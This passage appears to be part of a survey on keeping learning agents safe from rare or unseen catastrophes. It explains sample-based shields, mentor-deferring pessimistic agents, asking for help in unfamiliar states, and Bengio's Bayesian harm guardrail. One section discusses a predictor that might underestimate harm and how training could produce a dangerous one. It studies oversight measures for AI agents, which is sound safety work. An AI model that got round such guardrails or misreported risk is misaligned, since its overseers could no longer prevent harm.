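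Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, consider the assumption fairly mild in many realistic cases. For example, chemists usually know bounds on the rates of the reactions they study, and the smallest probability is easy to find in the text of a model written in the language of PRISM, a standard model checker. Under this assumption, the paper's method often produced reasonably precise results within minutes. An earlier method with the same kind of guarantee could take longer than the age of the universe on a system with a dozen states.

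In both examples, the minimum comes from knowledge of the system, not from the samples. A minimum is much harder to justify for a warehouse, partly because it depends on how the engineers define states and steps. If they divide "skidded" into 100 possible resting positions, each position may have only a hundredth of the original probability. If a step covers ten robots, each with an independent 1% chance of stalling, the chance that all ten stall together is 10⁻²⁰. A minimum that suits a coarse model of one robot can therefore be far too high for a detailed model of the same warehouse.

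Engineers can also rule out unseen results if they know how many results an action can have. If a valve can only open, close or jam, and they have seen all three, they haven't missed any. But someone still has to establish that a fourth result is impossible, and samples can't show that.

### Shields built from samples

The shields in the earlier examples relied on transition probabilities that someone had supplied. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues build one from samples in three steps:

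1. They run a simulator many times for every action in every state and count the results.
2. For each transition, they calculate an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. Together, the intervals define a set of MDPs, called a *robust MDP*.
3. They give the agent a risk budget to divide among the next states, as in the budget shield described earlier. The shield now checks each division against the worst probabilities in the set.

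The shield therefore limits an upper probability of harm. The two crossings and the ramp show how this works. Suppose the true chance of a collision is 10% at each, the limit on total risk is 0.2, and exactly 10% of the samples of each end in a collision. The table uses a separate 95% interval for each probability:

| Samples of each | Highest credible chance of a collision | Worst-case risk if the robot waits at both crossings | Worst-case risk if it cuts across one |
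|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.8% | 0.218 | 0.389 |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 0.120 | 0.226 |
| 20,000 | 10.4% | 0.104 | 0.197 |

With 50 samples, even the most careful policy exceeds the limit, so no shield exists. With 1,000, the robot can't cut across every time, but it can choose at random to cut across at one crossing on about three trips in four, which lowers its worst-case risk to 0.2. With 20,000, it can always cut across at one crossing, as it could if the engineers knew the true probabilities.

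Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every policy the shield allows meets the limit for every MDP in the set. If the shield uses the exact worst-case risks, it also doesn't reduce the reward that such a policy could earn. As samples accumulate, the set shrinks and the shield becomes less restrictive.

The experiments used two versions each of three simulated tasks: streaming media, crossing a grid that contains bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. One version of the robust shield used information about which transitions existed, and another used only a minimum transition probability. Both met the safety limits in the tests. A shield based on maximum likelihood estimates often earned more reward, but it frequently broke the limits with small or moderate numbers of samples. With many samples, the robust shields earned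 nearly as much as a shield based on the true model. With too few, constructing them was sometimes impossible, as in a version of Pac-Man with slippery floors.

These results concern common failures, since the limits on the probability of a violation ranged from 1% to 50%. Each measurement used 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a violation would give an upper bound of only about 6% on that probability, so assurance for the 1% limit comes from the proof. The sampling was also extensive, with 20,000 samples for each of the simplified Pac-Man model's 4,624 states, or about 92 million simulated steps for each available action.

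The confidence level also matters. The experiments used 95%, so there was up to a 5% chance that the true model lay outside the set and the guarantee didn't apply. A limit of one in a million would mean little with a 5% chance that it didn't hold. If no failures occur, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% requires only about 4.6 times as many samples.

### Learning from old records or on the job

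A simulator lets engineers try dangerous actions harmlessly and as often as they like. Two other methods from 2026 do without that freedom:

| Method | Source of the samples | Knowledge required in advance | What the shield limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | A simulator, for every state and action | Which transitions exist, or a minimum probability | Total risk from the start |
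| Galesloot and colleagues | A fixed record of past behavior | Which transitions exist | Risk from the current state onward |
| Brorholt and colleagues | The agent's own experience as it learns | Which transitions exist | Risk over a set number of future steps |

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses records of an existing policy to find a better one. Its shield calculates the worst-case risk of each action and blocks those above a threshold. If the records contain few examples of an action, its intervals are wide, and the shield is likely to block it. The shield does not count risks the agent has already taken, so it has the same weakness that let a robot cut across both crossings.

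Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four simulated tasks. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the largest task, a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield scored better than the average run without it. Safety was harder to measure, and they inferred it partly from the scores. A negative average score means that the policy sometimes reaches a bad state, but a positive one doesn't prove that the policy never reaches one, because rewards can outweigh occasional accidents.

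Their formula for the intervals also works poorly for rare events. They chose it for simplicity and note that tighter methods exist. Its margin of error shrinks as 1/√n, while the bound for an event that never occurs in n samples shrinks as 1/n. After 3,000 samples without the event, the simple formula still allows a probability of about 2.5%, compared with 0.1% under the tighter bound. Reaching 0.1% with the simple formula would take about 1.8 million samples.

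In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start with no data and update the shield as the agent learns. At first, every action typically looks too dangerous, so the shield falls back on the actions closest to the safest one. This can keep the agent from collecting data that would show other actions are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield and act at random on 5% of its steps.

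The results varied by task. In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in, the final policy failed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with one. In an aircraft task, the final policy still failed in about 8% of episodes with the shield, although the shield's threshold was 5%. The shield was mostly using its fallback rule there, which doesn't enforce the threshold.

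None of the shields that start from a list of transitions can detect a transition missing from that list. If a worker can enter the aisle through a gate that the engineers forgot, more data will only improve the estimates for the other routes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' second version could detect the gate, but only if people use it often enough to exceed the assumed minimum.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

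Engineers can study some rare events by splitting them into more common ones, as aircraft manufacturers do with backup pumps. For example, the injury requires both a skid and a person in the way. If no skid occurs in 3,000 trials and nobody is in the way in another 3,000, then each event has a probability of at most one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. If the two events are independent, the probability of both is at most one in a million, with about 90% confidence. Testing for the injury directly would take three million trials instead of 6,000.

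As with the pumps, the saving in trials depends on skids and people being independent. The owner could check this by counting how often the two coincide, but ruling out a rate above one in a million that way takes three million trials with no coincidence, and the split was meant to avoid running that many.

Butler and Finelli make this objection to running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote. They argue that no feasible experiment can show that the programs fail independently at the required level. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the programs probably don't, because if one fails on an input, the input is probably difficult and the others are more likely to fail on it too. In experiments they cite, using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently.

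### Learned simulators

Developers of robots and self-driving cars increasingly use neural world models, networks that learn to predict what will happen next. An owner could train one on a million recorded trips and then simulate three billion more. If no simulated trip has an accident, the probability of an accident *in the simulator* is at most one in a billion. But the real trips, if they were also free of accidents, support a bound of only three in a million. Simulated trips can reveal dangerous combinations of familiar events, but they can't show how often events missing from the recordings happen.

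Ordinary accuracy scores hardly measure whether a model gives rare transitions the right probability. A common score penalizes a model by −ln(q) when an event to which it gave probability q occurs. Suppose brakes fail once in a million uses. One model gives the correct probability, and another gives one in a billion. Their average penalties differ by only about 0.000006 per use. In a test with a million uses, there is a 37% chance that no failure occurs, and then the wrong model gets the slightly better score. Training on data without failures also pushes the estimated probability of failure toward zero.

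The network's design determines which mistake the possibilistic test makes. If the network predicts a single next state, every other outcome is impossible in the model. If it uses a softmax over a fixed list of outcomes, every outcome on the list is possible after every action, and anything missing from the list is impossible. In both cases, the set of outcomes the model treats as possible does not reflect evidence about what can really happen.

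Zou (2026) argues in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that predicting the effects of a change requires a model of causes and not just of correlations. A world model may learn that poor visibility is associated with collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens when visibility, the sensors or the vehicle's abilities change. The paper reports no experiments.

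Suppose the recorded trips come from human drivers who always slowed down in fog. They had few accidents, so a model trained on their trips might predict that fog is harmless. A planner that relies on this prediction could drive through fog at full speed. Recording more trips by the same drivers wouldn't correct the model, because none of those trips would include driving fast in fog. Someone has to collect that data, perhaps on a closed track with dummies in place of people, or give the system information about the danger before it encounters fog.

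## Acting safely before the danger has been seen

A robot could find out whether fog is dangerous by driving through it at full speed, but it might be destroyed before it could use what it learned. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem to its simplest form, called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no information about which is which.

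Suppose the warehouse robot comes to two dark ramps. One leads to the loading dock, the other ends in a drop, and the robot can't return from either. Its observations before it chooses are the same whichever ramp is safe, so any learning method goes left with the same probability p in both cases. The robot falls with probability p if the right ramp is safe and 1 − p if the left ramp is safe, and one of these probabilities must be at least 1/2.

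The choice of test makes no difference. Either ramp could end in a fall, so both fail the possibilistic test. Choosing by coin toss reduces the upper probability of a fall to 0.5, and no way of choosing a ramp lowers it further, so the worst-case expected harm is at least half the harm of a fall. If an owner assigns a 99.9% probability to the left ramp being safe, the calculated risk is small only because of that assumption. If the robot may park instead, it passes all three tests but never reaches the dock. Watching the rest of the warehouse for a year wouldn't help the robot choose, because the two worlds differ only in the ramps.

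*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a related result that a learner certain to find the best policy eventually in any environment must at some point try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible, for example because the agent returns to the start after each episode. Some researchers judge an agent only by how well it does from its present position, so a robot at the bottom of a drop counts as a success if it acts as well as it can from there. Others supply the missing knowledge in advance, as a list of catastrophic actions or a policy known to be safe. When nobody can supply that knowledge in advance, the agent needs either someone to ask or a way to guard against dangers it has imagined but not seen.

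### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that uses both. It starts with a list of world models, possibly infinite, each with a positive prior probability. After each observation, it multiplies each model's probability by the probability that the model gave to what happened, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new probabilities are called the *posterior*. To choose an action, the agent

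1. takes models in order of posterior probability, highest first, until their total exceeds a number β, such as 0.95;
2. finds the lowest expected reward of each policy under any of these models;
3. follows the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

Suppose the robot can take a long route, for a reward of 0.6, or a new ramp. A model with 80% of the probability predicts a reward of 0.9 for the ramp, one with 16% predicts 0.7, and one with 4% predicts that the ramp collapses, for a reward of 0. With β at 0.95, the robot considers only the first two models and takes the ramp, because both predict a reward of at least 0.7. With β at 0.99, it also considers the third model and takes the long route.

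This agent would rarely try anything new on its own, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or a policy known to be safe. To decide when to defer, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor from their posteriors and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

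The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. If the list of models is rich enough, it contains both the true model and a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No data gathered before E can change the relative probability of the two models. This makes Heaven or Hell hopeless, but here it protects the agent. As long as the agent considers the twin, any action that brings about E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will do something else or hand over to the mentor. If the mentor then brings about E and the rewards continue, the observations rule out the twin and the agent is free to do the same.

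Let w be the prior probability of the true model and c × w that of its twin. The probability that the agent *never* causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

If w is one in a thousand and c is one in ten, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.999999. The guarantee can fail if an unlucky series of observations lowers the probabilities of the true model and the twin together until the twin drops out of the set. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.

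The agent therefore has a possibilistic aim, which is to avoid E if any model under consideration makes E ruinous, whatever that model's probability. The guarantee is only probabilistic, because the model that matters is highly likely but not certain to be under consideration. The remaining risk covers the agent's whole life, so it doesn't accumulate from trip to trip as the risk of a skid does.

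The theorem applies only if the past and the chosen action together determine whether E happens. E can be "driving onto a ramp that has more than a 1% chance of collapsing", but it can't be the collapse itself if that depends on chance, and the agent may accept a small risk of such a collapse. E must also be simple enough for the models to compute. Some limit on complexity is unavoidable, because every moment is unprecedented under some description, such as "the robot's 4,817th trip on a Tuesday".

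The agent can also take most of the steps toward an event that the mentor completes. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns more. The agent learns to favor heads, so an observer will eventually become 99% sure that the choices are biased. This would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the theorem implies that the choice that brings the observer to 99% is very probably one of the mentor's.

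No computer could run Cohen and Hutter's agent with a rich list of models. Ebtekar and Cohen's version is simpler, though still not computable in its general form. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. It maximizes ordinary expected reward, and a mentor takes over whenever the best value it expects falls to −1 or below.

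Suppose L is 100 and a new action brings a reward of 1 forever with probability 1 − p, and −100 forever with probability p. Its value is 1 − 101p. An agent with a routine worth 0.9 will try the new action only if p is below about 0.1%. If every option is like the new action, the mentor takes over once p reaches about 2%. In effect, the agent applies an expected-harm test with a very large penalty for the unknown. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that when the agent chooses for itself, it never causes a sufficiently simple event that no mentor has caused before. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, they also show how fast the agent catches up with its best mentor.

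The agent still needs a great deal of mentoring. In the schedule used for the proof, it starts a period of mentor control at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ sets how far ahead the agent looks. With γ at 0.99, mentors would control about 70% of steps around the millionth step and still about 4% around the trillionth.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

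Plaut and colleagues don't use a prior over worlds. Their agent observes the state and may ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in that state. The agent never observes how risky its actions were, just as a driver who finishes a trip without an accident doesn't learn how likely one was. The goal is for the agent to become almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

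To reuse an answer, the agent needs similar states to call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For some constant L and all states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

So if the robot is in s and copies what the mentor did in s′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two states. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably calls for the same treatment as a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger jumps at 3 mm, the description of the state has to place the two cases far apart.

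This assumption alone isn't enough. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's share of questions falls to zero, there are environments in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. Their construction divides an aisle of length 1 into 10,000 sections. In each section the robot must keep left or right, and a coin toss has decided which side is safe. The risk on the wrong side rises from zero at the edges of the section to one in 20,000 in the middle, which satisfies local generalization with L = 1.

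Suppose the robot faces this choice a million times, at random points in the aisle, and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and there it can only guess, so it will choose the wrong side about 450,000 times, at an average risk of one in 40,000 each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000. Asking once in every section would solve this case, but the same rate of questioning would fail over a longer period if the aisle were divided more finely.

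The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. "Keep left up to some point, then right" is such a class, because each answer rules out many of the possible policies. An arbitrary list of lefts and rights is not. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. A learning program predicts the mentor's action, using answers to occasional random questions.
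2. The agent finds the nearest recorded state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is farther away than a distance ε, the agent asks and does what the mentor says. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.

The learning program limits the number of wrong predictions, and the distance check limits the added risk of each one to L × ε. With L = 1, ε = 0.00001 and 100 wrong predictions, the total added risk is at most 0.1%. A smaller ε would reduce the risk but require more questions. Plaut and colleagues show how to choose ε so that the total added risk and the rate of questions both approach zero as the period gets longer.

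The 2024 guarantee compares the agent with the mentor in the states that the agent reaches, so it doesn't directly measure whether the mentor would have reached better ones. The 2025 paper compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same start, and an agent that ends up in Hell loses reward on every later step. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward still approaches or exceeds the mentor's, even with infinitely many states and no resets.

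The cost depends on n, the number of measurements that describe a state. Over T steps, the limit on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constant factors, this gives:

| Measurements per state | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

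These figures come from an upper bound, so an agent may need fewer questions in practice. The bound grows this way because covering a line at ten points takes ten answers, while covering a ten-dimensional space equally finely takes ten billion. A single camera image contains thousands of measurements. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

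The agent also has to recognize when a state is unfamiliar. If a wet ramp and a dry one look nearly the same to the robot's camera, the distance between them will be small and the robot won't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

### A theory that is credible and predicts harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes a guardrail that needs no mentor and checks each action against competing theories of the world. Averaging the theories' predictions can hide a danger that only a less probable theory predicts. The guardrail therefore looks for a credible theory that predicts a high risk of harm, and treats that prediction as an upper bound on the true risk.

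Suppose there are two theories about a wet ramp, the Grip theory, with a prior probability of 95%, and the Slip theory, with 5%. Driving onto the ramp causes an accident with probability 0.001 if the Grip theory is true and 0.5 if the Slip theory is true. Engineers can test a sample of the surface in a laboratory, where the Slip theory predicts a slip half the time and the Grip theory predicts none.

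One version of the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the harm it predicts and uses the theory with the largest product. Before any tests, the products are 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 for Grip and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for Slip, so the guardrail uses Slip's figure of 0.5. The other version ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined total for itself and the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm prediction among those it keeps. In the table, α is just below 0.0005.

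| Tests without a slip | Probability of the Slip theory | Average prediction | Largest product | Highest kept prediction | Chance of this record if Slip is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.026 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.0018 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 in 32 |
| 7 | 0.04% | 0.0012 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 in 128 |

With a risk limit of 0.05, the average would allow the robot onto the ramp before any tests, while both cautious versions would stop it. After five clean tests, the largest-product method would allow it too. If the Slip theory is true, there is a 1 in 32 chance of making this mistake. The theorem for this method guarantees only that its bound becomes correct after enough independent data from an unchanging source, and does not specify how much is enough.

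The version that keeps a set of theories has a stronger guarantee, which holds even if the data change over time. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is correct at every moment. Here δ is 1%, because 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. This is consistent with the table, where the method wrongly drops a true Slip theory with probability 1 in 128, or 0.8%.

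The guardrail works only if the true theory has a positive prior probability. Suppose the ramp is about to collapse under the robot's weight and neither theory accounts for this. The true theory then has a prior of zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by other numbers, it stays at zero whatever the test results. The guardrail will report a risk of 0.001 for a ramp that is certain to collapse. For this reason, Bengio assumes a "sufficiently broad prior" in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

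But a guardrail that allows for very improbable theories may block almost everything. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a billion, a 99% guarantee requires an α below 10⁻¹¹, and the guardrail must then account for any theory that predicts harm and has more than a tiny share of the probability. A shield has the same problem if it keeps every transition that the samples haven't ruled out. The guardrail would assign a risk of 1 to each of the two dark ramps and block both.

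The paper reports an experiment with a simulated ten-armed slot machine. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features count toward the reward. There are 1,024 possible rules, all equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. Each setting ran for 10,000 games of up to 25 turns.

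With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. The guarantee holds only for α well below 1/1,024. With large α, the guardrail's risk estimate was still at or above the true risk more often than the theorem required. But for actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low. The overestimates were mostly for safer actions, where they matter less.

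### Will the predictor report the danger?

A real guardrail would use a neural network to approximate the posterior, and the network might underestimate harm even where the exact posterior would not. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, has since worked on this problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates how probable statements are without pursuing goals. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed that the ramp is safe" from "the ramp is safe", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of harm too much.

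Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

Pr(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all the predictors that training could start from by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is small because causing a serious disaster would take many coordinated underestimates of harm, and that C is small because training doesn't reward such coordination, but they don't measure either number. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions proposed experiments to test them.

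This leaves the main problem open for a danger that nobody has observed. The theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior, not by the real world. If the data contain no evidence that the ramp could collapse, a predictor that accurately reports the posterior's low risk counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards is a separate question. More computing power can bring a predictor closer to the posterior, as Bengio points out, but the posterior can still be wrong if the evidence is missing.

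### Who could be the mentor?

Ebtekar and Cohen require only that the mentor know a safe action, which is easier than recognizing every catastrophic one. A worker who has never seen a battery fire can still tell the robot to leave a swollen battery where it is. Cohen and Hutter add that some disasters may require such complicated plans that a human mentor would never cause one by accident, even if the mentor couldn't recognize it.

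This works when the familiar action is safe, but in a new situation the familiar action may be dangerous. A worker who knows only paper fires might use water on a burning lithium battery, which could make some battery fires worse. For this worker, the choice between water and retreat is another Heaven or Hell problem, and the agent will copy whichever the worker chooses.

The agent may also ask its mentor for help too late. A mentor who would never have sent the robot down a steep ramp may not know how to stop it halfway down. Getting help also takes time. A driver who needs ten seconds to take over a car can't prevent a crash that is eight seconds away, however skilled he is.

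Using several mentors doesn't necessarily make the agent safer. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent avoids what *all* its mentors avoid, so once one mentor has caused an event, the agent may cause it too. An extra mentor can teach the agent better strategies, but every mentor has to be safe. Ebtekar and Cohen also allow trusted AI policies as mentors, which could answer faster than people and at any hour. But someone must first show that such a policy is safe in situations nobody has tested, and sampling can't show that.

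An agent can also learn from near misses. Plaut and colleagues point out that a person who has had serious food poisoning will be more careful with food, though their model doesn't include this kind of learning. A robot that slides ten centimeters on a ramp could learn about the drop without reaching it, if the danger gives some warning. If an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, the 2024 paper suggests that it may be better not to use AI for it at all.
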